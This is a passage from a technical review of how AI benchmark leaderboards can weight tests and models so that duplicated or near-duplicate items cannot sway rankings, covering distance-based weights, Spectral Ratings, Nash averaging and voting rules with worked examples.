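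The division also does not stop clones from diluting a weak channel. It even introduces this problem into the December version of the score, since the plain sum did not have it. One of the December examples has four channels, each with a weight of 1, and recall of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The penalty is 2.72 out of a maximum of 39.87, which gives an order of 0.932. Adding four copies of the best channel raises the penalty to 3.33 but doubles the maximum, so order rises to 0.958.

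Dividing by the maximum would work if R responded correctly to clones. If each of two clones had half the original's 1 − R, together they would have the effective weight of one channel, and the order would be the same as before the cloning. The formula could therefore correct for clones, but Kayadibi doesn't supply the rule for R that this requires.

### Variety, near-clones and new labels

The November paper adds a measure called variety, which is high when many channels contribute equally to the total penalty:

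variety = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ m

Here p is a channel's share of the total penalty and m is the number of channels with a penalty above zero. If two channels have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, variety is 0.47. Splitting the larger one into nine near-clones gives ten channels with shares of about 0.1 each, which raises variety to almost 1 even though the system's weaknesses are the same.

Kayadibi combines the two measures into a "perfection" score, by default the square root of variety times order. In the December example with four channels, perfection is 0.891. Splitting the weakest channel into two nearly identical halves raises variety from 0.85 to 0.94 and perfection to 0.937, while the penalty stays at about 2.72 and order at 0.932. The perfection score therefore changes when someone splits a channel, even though the original score it is built on does not.

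Kayadibi's merging rule would undo this split if the halves were identical. The rule requires two channels to have the same weight and the same penalty in every session. A recall of 0.801 instead of 0.800 in a single session would prevent a merge, and a slightly different weight would too, even if the results matched exactly. The November paper defines a distance that would be small for such pairs, but its rule merges channels only when the distance is zero.

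An exact copy under a new name counts as identical because the rule ignores names. But the rule adds the two weights together, so the copy still has extra influence on the penalty.

The claim about relabelling rests on a separate penalty for insufficient support. A channel's support is a weighted sum of its own previous recall and the current recall of other channels. If its current recall is higher than its support, the formula adds a penalty. Kayadibi may use "relabelling" to mean a change in what a channel asserts, rather than an old test under a new name. But the formula does not use names, so a relabelled copy can avoid the penalty by getting full support from the original, or from its own last result if its recall is stable.

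The penalty can also apply to real improvement. In the December script, one channel's recall rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but its support is only 0.36. Its penalty for lack of support is 0.736, the same as its penalty for imperfect recall. A genuinely new test with no history and no links to other channels would receive an even larger penalty for lack of support, while a copy of an existing test could avoid it.

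### The evidence so far

Only Kayadibi's first paper reports an experiment on a real model. It tested whether ChatGPT-5.0 could follow instructions to answer "Monday" when asked what day it was and to keep count of the experiments. In 20 sessions that each began a new conversation, the model always gave the right day but got the count right only once. In another 20 sessions within one continuous conversation, it made no mistakes.

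If the count has all the weight, the average penalty is 18.9 in the first set of sessions and 0 in the second. That gap depends heavily on ε, which was 0.000001 in this experiment. If ε were 0.001, as in the later scripts, the average penalty in the first set would be 9.5.

The experiment shows that the score responds to failures of recall, but it doesn't test how the score responds to clones, because there are only two channels, neither repeats the other, and Kayadibi sets R to 0 throughout. A journal version, *Redundancy-as-masking*, was published in March 2026 and describes the same 25-day study.

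The November paper contains proofs and no data. Its results section describes the properties as confirmed. That is fair for the algebra, but the proofs don't show that the score resists gaming in use. The December paper runs six toy scripts on invented numbers and leaves tests on real models to future work. Kayadibi's August 2026 paper adds theorems about long-run behaviour but includes no data and no new clone test.

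### How to read an invariance claim

A score is invariant under an operation if the operation leaves it unchanged. To check a claim that clones don't affect a score, an auditor needs to compare the scores before and after adding a clone. Comparing the score for two clones with the score for their merged version tests only whether merging changes the score.

A useful test needs at least two components and two systems, with each system stronger on a different component. The auditor duplicates one component, recalculates the weights by the published rule, and checks whether the systems' scores or ranking change. Repeating the test with a slightly altered copy shows whether the protection depends on an exact match. If the rule relies on a declared quantity such as R, the auditor should also change that quantity for one component at a time, because a uniform change may cancel out.

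Before trusting the result, the auditor can run the same test on a plain weighted average, which has no protection against clones. If the average passes, the test can't show that any other score is protected.

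## Sharing weight among near-duplicates

A designer can measure how far apart the tests are and let the weights change gradually with distance, which avoids the all-or-nothing choice of a threshold. A lightly reworded maths test then shares nearly all its weight with the original, while a statistics test might share only a little.

### Five requirements for the weights

Berriaud and Wattenhofer set out what a rule for sharing weight among near-duplicates should satisfy. The designer supplies a set S of tests and a distance d(x, y) between each pair, which is small for near-duplicates and large for unrelated tests. A weighting function f gives each test x a weight f(S)(x), and the weights add up to 1.

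- Positive weight: f(S)(x) > 0 for every test x.
- Symmetry: f(S)(x) = f(S)(σ(x)) whenever σ rearranges the tests without changing any distance.
- Similar weights for similar tests, or clone fairness: if d(x, y) ≤ δ, then |f(S)(x) − f(S)(y)| ≤ ε.
- Continuity: if every test moves by at most δ, so that S becomes S′ and x becomes x′, then |f(S)(x) − f(S′)(x′)| ≤ ε.
- Locality: if somebody adds a test x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ δ, then |f(S)(z) − f(S ∪ {x′})(z)| ≤ ε for every test z with d(x, z) ≥ α.

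In the last three, the designer can choose any tolerance ε, however small, and there must be a distance δ small enough to guarantee it. The same δ must work for every list of tests (for continuity, every list of the same length). If δ could depend on the list, clone fairness would be trivial, because any δ below the smallest gap in that list would satisfy it. Tests at least α apart count as unrelated.

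Positive weight means that adding a test never removes another from the composite. Clone fairness guards against a subtler attack, in which someone adds versions of a test that take all the weight from the original.

Equal weighting meets the first four requirements but violates locality, because adding a copy of the maths test reduces the weight on code, even if code is unrelated to maths. Dropping one of the two copies violates the positive weight requirement, and merging tests above a similarity threshold violates continuity.

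If maths, code and law are equally far apart, symmetry gives each a third of the weight. If someone then adds a near-copy of the maths test, locality keeps code and law close to a third each, and clone fairness splits the remaining third almost evenly between the two maths tests. Model B therefore stays ahead of model A, at about 66.7 to 63.3.

### Why copies of copies cause a conflict

Locality protects distant tests but lets the total weight of the copies and their neighbours change. A stronger rule, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer call class continuity, would require all the versions of a test together to have nearly the same weight as the original single test. They show that this rule conflicts with clone fairness. Their example uses points in three-dimensional space, but it also applies to tests.

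1. A composite has one code test and one maths test. By symmetry, each gets 1/2.
2. The designer replaces the maths test with two close versions, M1 and M2, equally far from code. Class continuity gives them about 1/2 together, and symmetry makes that 1/4 each.
3. The designer replaces M2 with two versions that are far closer to each other than to M1. Class continuity leaves M1 at about 1/4, and the two new versions share the other quarter, with 1/8 each.

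The three maths tests can be arbitrarily close together and M1 still has twice the weight of each of the other two. If the designer moves the tests slightly so that they are equally far from each other, symmetry gives each a weight of 1/6. This tiny movement changes M1's weight from 1/4 to 1/6, so the weights of individual tests aren't continuous either.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep clone fairness and settle for locality, so a copy of the maths test may still change the weight of a moderately related test, such as physics, if that test lies within α.

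### Dividing up the space between tests

One way to turn distances into weights is to treat each test as a point in space and measure how much of the space belongs to it. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) did this for a related problem in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. Developers often train language models on people's choices between alternative answers, and many similar answers can distort the reward function learned in training. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard algorithm is not robust to near-copies, and they make it robust by giving less weight to answers that resemble others. In their experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

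The weights come from a Voronoi diagram, which assigns every point of the space to the nearest alternative. Alternatives with larger regions get more weight. For example, if a maths test is at 0.2 and a code test at 0.8 on a line from 0 to 1, the boundary is at 0.5 and each test gets half the line. If somebody adds maths versions at 0.19 and 0.21, the three maths tests together get 50.5% of the line, but the original's region shrinks to the stretch from 0.195 to 0.205, or 1%.

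Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that near-identical items can get entirely different weights, and that the weights jump when near-copies become exact copies. The uneven split doesn't matter if all the versions produce the same scores, but a developer could surround the original with versions on which its own model does slightly better, and the original would then hardly count. The weights also depend on where the space ends. If the line ran from 0 to 2, the code test would have 75% of the weight before anybody added a copy.

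Berriaud and Wattenhofer's own construction replaces regions with votes. Each point within a distance r of any test has a vote, which is split equally among all the tests within r of that point. A test's weight is its share of the total vote. Suppose r is 1, two maths tests lie at 0 and 0.2 on a line, and a code test lies at 10. Each maths test gets all the votes from 0.2 units of the line and half the votes from the 1.8 units it shares with the other, for a total of 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. The code test gets 2. The maths tests together have 2.2/4.2, or 52.4% of the weight, compared with 67% under equal weighting.

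This rule meets all five requirements for ordinary straight-line distances, with α equal to 2r. But an exact calculation may involve up to 2ⁿ overlapping regions for n tests, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate the weights from random points. The result also depends on the number of dimensions. Text embeddings often have hundreds, and in 768 dimensions two balls of radius 1 with centres 0.2 apart overlap by less than 1% of their volume. The two maths tests would then get almost 67% again, even though no distance has changed. Restoring the sharing would require a much larger radius.

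### Linking tests at every radius

Berriaud and colleagues avoid both problems with a method that uses only the table of distances. It has four steps.

1. Choose a radius r and link every two tests whose distance is at most r.
2. Put two tests in the same class if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other tests.
3. Give every class the same weight and split it equally within the class. A test's weight is then 1/(number of classes × size of its class).
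4. Repeat this for every radius from 0 to α and average the results.

In symbols, if w(G_r)(x) is the weight from step 3 at radius r, the final weight is

f(S)(x) = ∫₀^α ν(r) × w(G_r)(x) dr

where ν says how much each radius counts. If all radii count equally, ν is 1/α.

Suppose the maths, code and law tests are all a distance of 1 apart, a reworded maths test is 0.1 from the original and 1 from the other two, and α is 0.5.

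| Radius | Classes | Maths share with two maths tests | Maths share with very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Every test separate | 1/2 | Close to 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | All maths tests, code, law | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average over radii | | 0.367 | Close to 0.467 |

The first row covers a fifth of the radii and the second covers four fifths. With two maths tests, B leads 66.3 to 64.7.

Step 2 deals with the chains that cause trouble for simple linking. In the earlier example, A's developer added a test about contracts written as software, which was close to both code and law. Simple linking merged these three tests into one group, leaving maths with half the weight. With step 2, the three tests have different links and stay in separate classes as long as the radius α is too small to link code directly to law. Each of the four tests then gets a quarter of the weight, and B leads 67.5 to 60.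 If α is large enough to link code and law, all three fall into one class and A leads again, so the designer needs to keep α below the distance between subjects that should count separately.

A single radius would also be easy to exploit. If three maths tests form a chain in which only neighbours are linked, their links differ, so they count as three tests. Averaging over radii limits the damage, because a third test can separate two near-copies in this way only at radii where it is linked to one and not the other. By the triangle inequality, that range of radii is no wider than the distance between the copies.

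The links change only when r passes one of the distances in the table. Even 148 benchmarks give at most 10,879 different sets of links, so a computer can evaluate them all and find the weights exactly.

### What an attacker can gain

In the table above, the maths share approaches 0.467 as the number of maths tests grows. A overtakes B once the share passes 0.4, which happens with five maths tests in all. If the maths versions are only 0.05 apart, every test is separate for just a tenth of the radii. The maths share then stays below 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4, so no number of copies puts A ahead.

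Berriaud and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Suppose an attacker adds any number of variants, all within a distance ρ of a target test t. If all radii count equally, the combined weight of the target and its variants is at most

W + 2 × n² × ρ/α

where n is the number of tests before the attack and W is the weight that t and all tests closer to it than α had at that point. The argument is short. No test at a distance of α or more can lose more than 2nρ/α, however many variants the attacker adds. There are at most n such tests, and the target's group can gain only what they lose, on top of the weight already in the neighbourhood.

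The number of variants doesn't appear in the bound, so the gain has a ceiling that doesn't depend on how many copies are added. But the bound is very loose. For the maths versions 0.05 apart, it comes to 1/3 + 2 × 9 × 0.05/0.5, or 2.13, although no share can exceed 1. With 148 benchmarks, ρ would have to be less than about 1/43,000 of α for the bound to fall below 1. A designer who wants to know the ceiling would need to calculate it for the actual list.

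Berriaud and colleagues ran a small simulation of a social media feed, where weight means visibility. An attacker added 20 variants of one post to a feed of 26 posts. The variants took close to half the feed under equal weighting, but about as much as a few independent posts under the new weights. In random feeds of 30 posts, the variants' share levelled off as their number grew, at a value roughly proportional to ρ/α.

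The attacker's best response is to spread the variants out. If three maths tests lie in a row, each 0.1 from the next, the maths share is 0.44 and A leads 67.6 to 65.6. If all three are 0.1 from each other, the share is 0.387 and B leads. Variants more than α apart count as unrelated tests. Berriaud and colleagues reply that widely spread messages may no longer support the same claim, so a defender can choose α to cover the range in which messages still support it. This reply is weaker for benchmarks, because a model that is good at maths will still score well on a maths test with an unusual description.

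A larger α also has a drawback. In the simulated feed, the weights also discounted six similar posts from independent users. On a leaderboard, they would likewise discount maths tests from six independent teams. This is less harmful for benchmarks than for opinions, because all six results stay in the composite and their average still reduces the error.

### One over the local density

Lin and Lin use a simpler rule, which needs one line of arithmetic per test. They convert each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1,

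k(d) = e^(−d²/(2h²))

where h, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A test's weight before rescaling is

u = 1 / (sum of its similarities to all tests, itself included)

A test's similarity to itself is 1, so a test with no neighbours gets a weight of 1. Two exact copies get 1/2 each. Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

To apply this to A and B, suppose there are m maths tests, each with similarity s to the others, and each model gets the same score on all of them. Code and law are unrelated to maths and to each other, so they have a weight of 1 each. The maths tests together have

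M = m / (1 + (m − 1)s)

which is the formula for the effective number of tests, with similarity in place of correlation. The maths share is M/(M + 2), and A overtakes B when this exceeds 0.4, or when M exceeds 4/3. As m grows, M approaches 1/s. At a similarity of 0.8, that limit is 1.25, so no number of near-copies puts A ahead. At 0.7 the limit is about 1.43. Six maths tests in all then produce a tie, and seven put A ahead, 66.1 to 66.0.

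Lin and Lin set h to a quarter of the median distance between tests, so each similarity corresponds to a fixed fraction of that median.

| Similarity between maths tests | Distance, as a share of the median | Maths tests needed to put A ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17% | No number is enough |
| 0.7 | 21% | 7 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.4 | 34% | 2 |

The weights change smoothly, with no threshold to cross, but the protection still disappears over a fairly narrow range of distances.

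Basing h on the median distance creates another weakness on short lists. Suppose maths, code and law tests are 1 apart and the maths tests are 0.1 apart from each other. With five maths tests, the median distance is 1, the maths tests have a similarity of 0.92, and B leads A by 66.5 to 63.9. Adding a sixth makes pairs of maths tests the majority, and the median drops to 0.1. The similarity between maths tests falls to 0.0003, so all six count almost in full and A leads B by 80 to 62.5. It would take more than 350 copies to cause this drop in the median on a list of 148 benchmarks, and Lin and Lin's results with four copies hardly depended on whether they recalculated h. A designer with a short list can prevent the problem by fixing h before accepting new tests.

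Copying a test can also reduce the weight of similar tests. Two tests with a similarity of 0.5 each have a weight of 1/1.5, or 0.67, before rescaling. If somebody lists the first test four times, its copies have a combined weight of 0.89 and the second test's weight falls to 0.33. Copies therefore share exactly the original test's weight only if that test has no similarity to any other. If a test's similarities to other tests sum to c, n copies of it have a combined weight of n/(n + c), so the gain over the original 1/(1 + c) can't exceed c.

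Lin and Lin point out that the sum of all the weights before rescaling matches a measure of biological diversity that Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold published in 2012, in which similar species count for less than distinct ones. For their 148 benchmarks, the sum is 104.4. When models have taken different tests, Lin and Lin calculate the densities separately for each model.

### Weighting single prompts with Spectral Ratings

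Benchmarks can contain thousands of prompts, many of them on the same few topics. *Spectral Ratings* (Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, 2026) weights each prompt by how much it overlaps with other prompts. It embeds each prompt as a vector v of length 1 with d coordinates, and the vectors of prompts with similar meanings point in similar directions.

The method first measures how heavily the benchmark covers each direction, by adding up a matrix over all N prompts:

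C = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … + v_N v_Nᵀ

If three prompts point in unrelated directions and the third appears three times, C has the entries 1, 1 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Whitening then multiplies by the inverse of C, which divides each direction by its coverage, so the third direction counts once and each copy contributes a third.

Some directions may have almost no prompts, and dividing by a number close to zero would magnify noise. Kaisers and colleagues therefore add a constant γ to the coverage of every direction, which gives C_γ = C + γI, where I is the identity matrix. The weight of a prompt is

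weight = h/d, where h = vᵀ C_γ⁻¹ v

Statisticians call h the leverage of a data point and use it to find points with unusual influence on a fitted line. A prompt has high leverage in a sparse region and low leverage in a dense cluster. The Spectral Average Rating multiplies each of a model's scores by the prompt's weight and adds the results. The weights depend only on the prompts, so a leaderboard can calculate them once and apply them to every new model.

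Kaisers and colleagues illustrate the method with three unrelated prompts and five invented models. Each of three "Experts" scores 1 on one prompt and 0 on the others. A "Peak Generalist" scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, and a "Safe Generalist" scores 0.2 throughout. Kaisers and colleagues then add copies of the third prompt. The table gives the plain average and the Spectral Average with γ = 0 for the two models that compete for first place.

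| Prompts | Peak Generalist, plain | Expert 3, plain | Peak Generalist, spectral | Expert 3, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| One copy of the third | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Two copies of the third | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

A single copy puts Expert 3 ahead on the plain average but leaves the Spectral Average unchanged. The same matrices also give a Spectral Minimum and a Spectral Maximum. The Spectral Minimum, a model's result in its worst direction, ranks the Safe Generalist first, while the Spectral Maximum ranks the Experts first.

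With γ above zero, copies do have an effect, but a limited one. Kaisers and colleagues prove that as the number of exact copies of a prompt grows without end, a model's rating approaches

original rating + (r − p)/d

where r is the model's score on the copied prompt and p is its performance in that direction according to the original prompts, shrunk towards zero by γ. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the embedding has 768 coordinates, endless copies of one prompt can move a rating by at most 1/768, or 0.13 points out of 100.

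The limit is less reassuring when there are few directions. With maths, code and law as three unrelated prompts and γ = 1, a single test has a leverage of 1/2, and m copies have a combined leverage of m/(m + 1). A and B tie when there are two copies of the maths test, and A leads when there are three. If γ is at most 1/3, no number of exact copies puts A ahead.

Setting γ to zero isn't a general solution, because the method then fails on near-copies. Two exact copies in an otherwise empty direction share a leverage of 1, but if their vectors differ even slightly, each gets a leverage of 1, because the small difference counts as a direction of its own. The same happens to every test in a list with fewer tests than coordinates, as long as no vector is a combination of the others. The inverse doesn't exist in this case, and with the standard substitute every test gets the same weight. The unregularised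 method would therefore make no difference for 148 benchmarks in 768 dimensions. It suits large sets of prompts, such as the 14,042 exam questions that Kaisers and colleagues apply it to.

Even with regularisation, the number of near-copies affects the ranking. Kaisers and colleagues simulated a benchmark of 100 varied prompts in 64 dimensions, with γ = 1, and added near-copies of one prompt at angles of about four to five degrees to it. A specialist in that prompt overtook a generalist at about 100 copies on the plain average and about 10,000 on the Spectral Average. The small differences between copies add up in all the other directions until they outweigh the original benchmark. The Spectral Average leaves a large margin for accidental clusters of similar questions, but a language model can easily write 10,000 variations. The neighbourhood-graph method's ceiling holds however many variations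 there are.

### Who chooses the distance

All these methods require someone to supply a trustworthy distance measure. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice to practitioners and point to existing research on comparing datasets. Berriaud and colleagues say the measure should be transparent and agreed upon, because it determines what counts as duplication and may affect people's income. The same applies to a leaderboard that influences which models customers buy.

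The distance measure can decide a ranking even when the list contains no copies. Suppose the list has only the original maths, code and law tests, and code and law have a similarity of 0.4. The inverse-density rule then gives code and law a weight of 1/1.4 each, which raises the share of maths from a third to 41%, and A leads 66.5 to 65.9. A's developer would gain by persuading the designer that code and law are alike, perhaps by arguing that both involve applying formal rules. Whoever writes the test descriptions could have the same effect without persuading anyone, by describing both tests in similar words.

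A developer who adds a copy of a test wants its description to differ from the original's. Lin and Lin used the language model Claude Fable 5 to describe Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, asking for 40 to 80 words on the subject, the abilities tested, the format and the answer language. They fixed the descriptions before the analysis so that nobody could adjust them to suit the results. But a developer could still translate a maths test and ask for written answers instead of multiple choice. An honest description would then differ in format and answer language, although the test would still mostly measure maths. Lin and Lin found that even paraphrases that kept the meaning and length of the original descriptions weakened the protection. They didn't test paraphrases written to defeat the rule.

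It is also unclear how well descriptions reflect what tests measure. On a separate collection of tasks, Lin and Lin found that similar descriptions identified tasks with shared questions better than chance. But after adjusting for general ability, they found almost no association between description similarity and the correlation between scores (0.014, 95% interval −0.028 to 0.061). This comparison used only 30 model configurations, so it doesn't rule out a modest link. The evidence better supports using descriptions to find repeated listings than to decide which skills overlap.

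Kaisers and colleagues embed the questions instead, but a manipulator can reword those too. They acknowledge that the embedding model may merge distinct ideas or separate synonyms. The method also requires access to the questions, which many benchmarks keep private to prevent models from training on them.

A designer could also calculate distances from the correlation r between two tests' scores. The simplest choice, 1 − r, can break the triangle inequality, which the neighbourhood-graph guarantees rely on. In the earlier chain, where neighbouring tests correlate at 0.8 and the outer two at 0.28, the distances would be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.72, so the outer tests would be further apart directly than the total of 0.4 through the middle test. Using the angle whose cosine is r avoids this and gives distances of 36.9°, 36.9° and 73.7°.

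Distances based on scores have the same weaknesses as the correlations behind them. Lin and Lin suggest taking distances from a method by Wu and colleagues instead. For each benchmark, the method finds passages of ordinary text whose predictability to a model correlates with the model's score, then compares benchmarks by those passages. Nobody has yet tested these distances as a basis for weights, and a different group of models could produce different distances. Some voting and game-based rules work directly from the results and need no distances.

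## Letting the results set the weights: games and voting rules

Weights based on distances between tests require someone to decide how alike the tests are, but other methods need only the results. Some treat the evaluation as a game and take the weights from its solution, while others treat it as an election. Both approaches come with guarantees about clones, which can be repeated tests or repeated models, but a rule that protects against one kind may not protect against the other.

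### Repeated tests and repeated models

A leaderboard can be treated as an election in which the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. Copying a test then adds a voter with the same ballot as an existing one, and copying a model adds a candidate.

Copied candidates are an old problem in voting. Suppose nine people vote, and five prefer A to B. If the candidate with the most first choices wins, A wins 5 to 4. Then A2, a copy of A, enters, and every voter ranks it next to A. Two of A's five supporters slightly prefer A2, so A drops to three votes and B wins with four.

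The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a criterion against this in 1987, called independence of clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) gives the version for two candidates, who are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Removing one clone should not change the result unless that clone was the winner, in which case the other should win.

Clones can also help a candidate. Suppose five of the nine voters prefer B this time, and everyone ranks A2 just below A. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, which orders the candidates the same way as averaging their ranks. B wins without A2, but when A2 is added, A gets 13 points and B gets 10. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, elects the right candidate in both examples because it eliminates A2 first.

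Tideman's criterion doesn't cover extra voters. If each test counts as one voter, and the maths test ranks model A first while the code and law tests rank model B first, B wins 2 to 1. Adding one copy of the maths test produces a tie, and adding a second puts A ahead. Instant runoff can't prevent this, and in a real election it shouldn't, because a second person with the same opinion deserves a second vote. Liu and colleagues therefore call the protection from voting theory one-sided.

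A plain average has the opposite weakness. Copying a model doesn't change any other model's average, but copying a test does.

Elo ratings, which come from matches between models, are vulnerable to copied models as well as repeated prompts. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three players. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 90% of the time, so all three have the same rating. Adding a copy of the third player lowers the first player's rating by 63 points and raises the second's by the same amount.

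### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging to resist both kinds of copying. The method uses a game between two players. One picks a model and wants a high score, and the other picks a test and wants that score to be low. Both can mix their choices. The test player might pick maths 40% of the time, for example. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. The test player's mix at equilibrium gives the weights, and a model's Nash average is its score under those weights.

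Only the share of maths matters for A and B, because each model scores the same in code as in law. The test player tries to minimise the higher of the two composite scores.

| Share of maths | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 0.4 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 1/2 | 70 | 65 | 70 |

The lowest value is 66. Maths therefore gets 0.4 of the weight, and code and law share the other 0.6. The model player picks A 20% of the time and B 80%, which makes the expected score 66 on every test, so the test player has no reason to change either.

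The plain average put B ahead by 3.3 points, but Nash averaging gives a tie. The models that the model player uses must all tie, because otherwise that player would drop the weaker ones.

Exact copies are harmless here because they give the players no new options. Weight on a copy of the maths test affects every model exactly as weight on the original does, so the two together still get 0.4. Similarly, B and a copy of B share B's 80%. The equilibrium doesn't determine how copies split their weight, so Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which is the most even one and gives each maths test 0.2.

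The same rule gives code and law 0.3 each. They count as clones only because these two models score alike on them, and another model can separate them. Suppose model D scores 60 in maths, 60 in code and 90 in law. It would get 69 at the old weights, so the test player raises code to 0.4 and cuts law to 0.2, at which point D also gets 66. D has the best plain average of the three models, at 70, but only ties for first under the new weights.

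Near-copies can change the weights completely. The reworded maths test from earlier, on which A scored 88 and B scored 61, would get no weight, because the original gives the models a lower composite score. If B had scored 58 on it, the reworded test would get the whole 0.4 and the original nothing, though the models' composite scores would fall only from 66 to 65.2. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump when the data change slightly. Nash averaging therefore fails two of Berriaud and Wattenhofer's requirements for weights: that every test gets some weight and that small changes in the tests have small effects.

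The guarantee for exact copies is also incomplete. The proof shows that splitting a test's weight among its copies produces another equilibrium, but not that the highest-entropy rule will select it. Suppose there are two tests, and the leading model scores 80 on both. Model E scores 70 and 30, and model F scores 52 on both. The leader gets 80 under any weights, so all weights are equilibria, and the rule selects the most even ones, a half each. F is second, with 52 to E's 50. If somebody copies the first test, the most even weights become a third each, and E overtakes F with 56.7, while the leader still scores 80.

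### Drawbacks of Nash averaging

The test player looks for whatever the leading models do worst, so a few tests can end up with all the weight. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applied Nash averaging to eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games. Only four games got any weight, and four programs tied for first. When human scores and a program that plays at random were added, four games again got all the weight, but only Breakout was among the original four. The human joined the tie, and one of the programs dropped out of it.

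Nash averaging gave stranger results for language models on AgentBench, which tests them on eight kinds of task, such as using a database or shopping on the web. GPT-4 came first on seven. Nash averaging gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping, the only task GPT-4 didn't win, and the rest to household tasks. GPT-4 then tied with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and generally weaker model.

Such a tie makes sense if an opponent will choose the tasks, as in security work. It misleads a customer who knows roughly which tasks the model will face, because six of the eight tasks didn't count.

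Nash averaging also gives designers no way to decide how much each task counts, so one who thinks maths deserves half the weight cannot set it. Balduzzi and colleagues concede this. Lanctot and colleagues reject invariance to copied tests as a goal, partly because, they argue, it leaves no way to make one task count more than another. This objection applies to Nash averaging but not to invariance in general, since a designer can set explicit weights and still stop copies from changing them.

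The weights also depend on which models are entered. Adding model D cut the weight of law, D's best subject, by a third. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the method can't detect differences between tests that don't show up in the current models' results, and they recommend using it with a diverse set of models. A developer who understands the rule could enter a model to change the weights. Submitting many variants of a model causes further problems even when the weights are fixed.

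Finally, the scores have to be on comparable scales. On raw Atari scores, the test player would put all its weight on a skiing game, because every program scores below −10,000 on it. Lanctot and colleagues therefore rescaled each game to run from 0 to 1. The choice of rescaling also affects the weights, and for A and B, min-max scores would raise the equilibrium weight on maths from 0.4 to 0.5.

### Tests as voters

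Lanctot and colleagues propose voting rules instead. Each test's ranking of the models is a vote, and the rule combines the votes. Scores from different tests don't need a common scale, because only the order within each test counts. The designer can also give some votes more weight than others.

The comparison covers nine rules, several of which limit the effect of cloned models on the ranking. Ranked pairs, Tideman's own rule, accepts head-to-head results from most to least decisive, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. The Schulze rule compares chains of head-to-head wins, where a chain's strength is that of its weakest win.

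Lanctot and colleagues favour a third rule, maximal lotteries, which also uses a game, but both players pick models. The payoff is the number of tests on which one player's model beats the other's, minus the number on which it loses. The equilibrium gives each model a probability of winning. If one model beats every other head to head, it gets a probability of 1. To rank all the models, they remove the winners and solve the game again for the rest.

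An imaginary contest between three competitors over five events shows how this differs from Elo. C finishes ahead of A in three events and ahead of B in three, while A finishes ahead of B in four. A and C each have six pairwise wins and four losses, so Elo rates them equally. Ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries all put C first because C wins both of its head-to-head comparisons.

On the Atari data, all nine voting rules ranked the same program first, and adding the human and the random player barely changed the order of the original eight. All nine also ranked GPT-4 first on AgentBench. The 54 Atari games produced 54 different orderings of the eight programs, so no game exactly duplicated another. An auditor can check for duplicate orderings in any complete table of results.

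Rankings discard the size of each win, a drawback of voting that *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out. A's 30-point lead in maths counts for no more than a one-point lead.

These rules don't protect against copied tests, but a designer can combine them with the weights discussed earlier. If two copies of the maths test have half a vote each, B still wins 2 to 1. Splitting each test's vote among its copies and then applying a clone-proof rule protects against exact copies of both tests and systems, and the designer keeps control of the weights.

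### Games with three players

Comparing two chatbots on a prompt can be treated as a game with three players, one for each model and one who picks the prompt. It may be more useful to reward the prompt player for finding prompts that separate the models than for finding prompts on which they score low. One player's gain is then no longer another's loss, and different equilibria can produce different ratings.

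The rule of choosing the most even equilibrium is even less reliable here. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In the most even of the game's three equilibria, both drivers usually swerve and occasionally go straight. If somebody lists "go straight" twice, that equilibrium becomes the least even of the three, so the rule picks a different one and the ratings change.

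Liu and colleagues fix this with a new measure of evenness, affinity entropy, which counts choices with identical payoffs as one. They tested it on 500 prompts and 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, compared each pair of models eight times on every prompt, making about 544,000 judgements. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly.

With 250 added prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500. When Liu and colleagues replaced their new measure with ordinary entropy, the equilibrium rankings changed too, so the protection came from the measure and not from the game itself. They also tested near-copies, made by adding small random changes to the payoffs. The equilibrium rankings shifted gradually, even with 1,000 added prompts, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

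Since the judge was also the model in first place, the experiment is weak evidence of which model was best. This matters less for the comparison before and after copying, because both methods use the same judge's ratings.

They also simulated developers pursuing the ratings, with each new model required to reach the top of the current ranking. Successive models specialised in whichever skill the prompts covered most under Elo, but improved across different skills under the equilibrium ratings. Because the skills and models were invented, the simulation shows an incentive that Elo creates but not how strongly real developers respond to it.

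Marris and colleagues avoid having to choose one equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which the players can coordinate their choices and none would gain, on average, by committing in advance to a single choice. The deviation rating of a choice x is

rating(x) = average of (payoff from always choosing x − payoff in the equilibrium)

Ratings can't exceed zero, and higher is better. To calculate them, a computer finds the equilibrium that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings that can't go any lower, and repeats the process for the rest. Several equilibria may give the same ratings, and it doesn't matter which one the computer finds.

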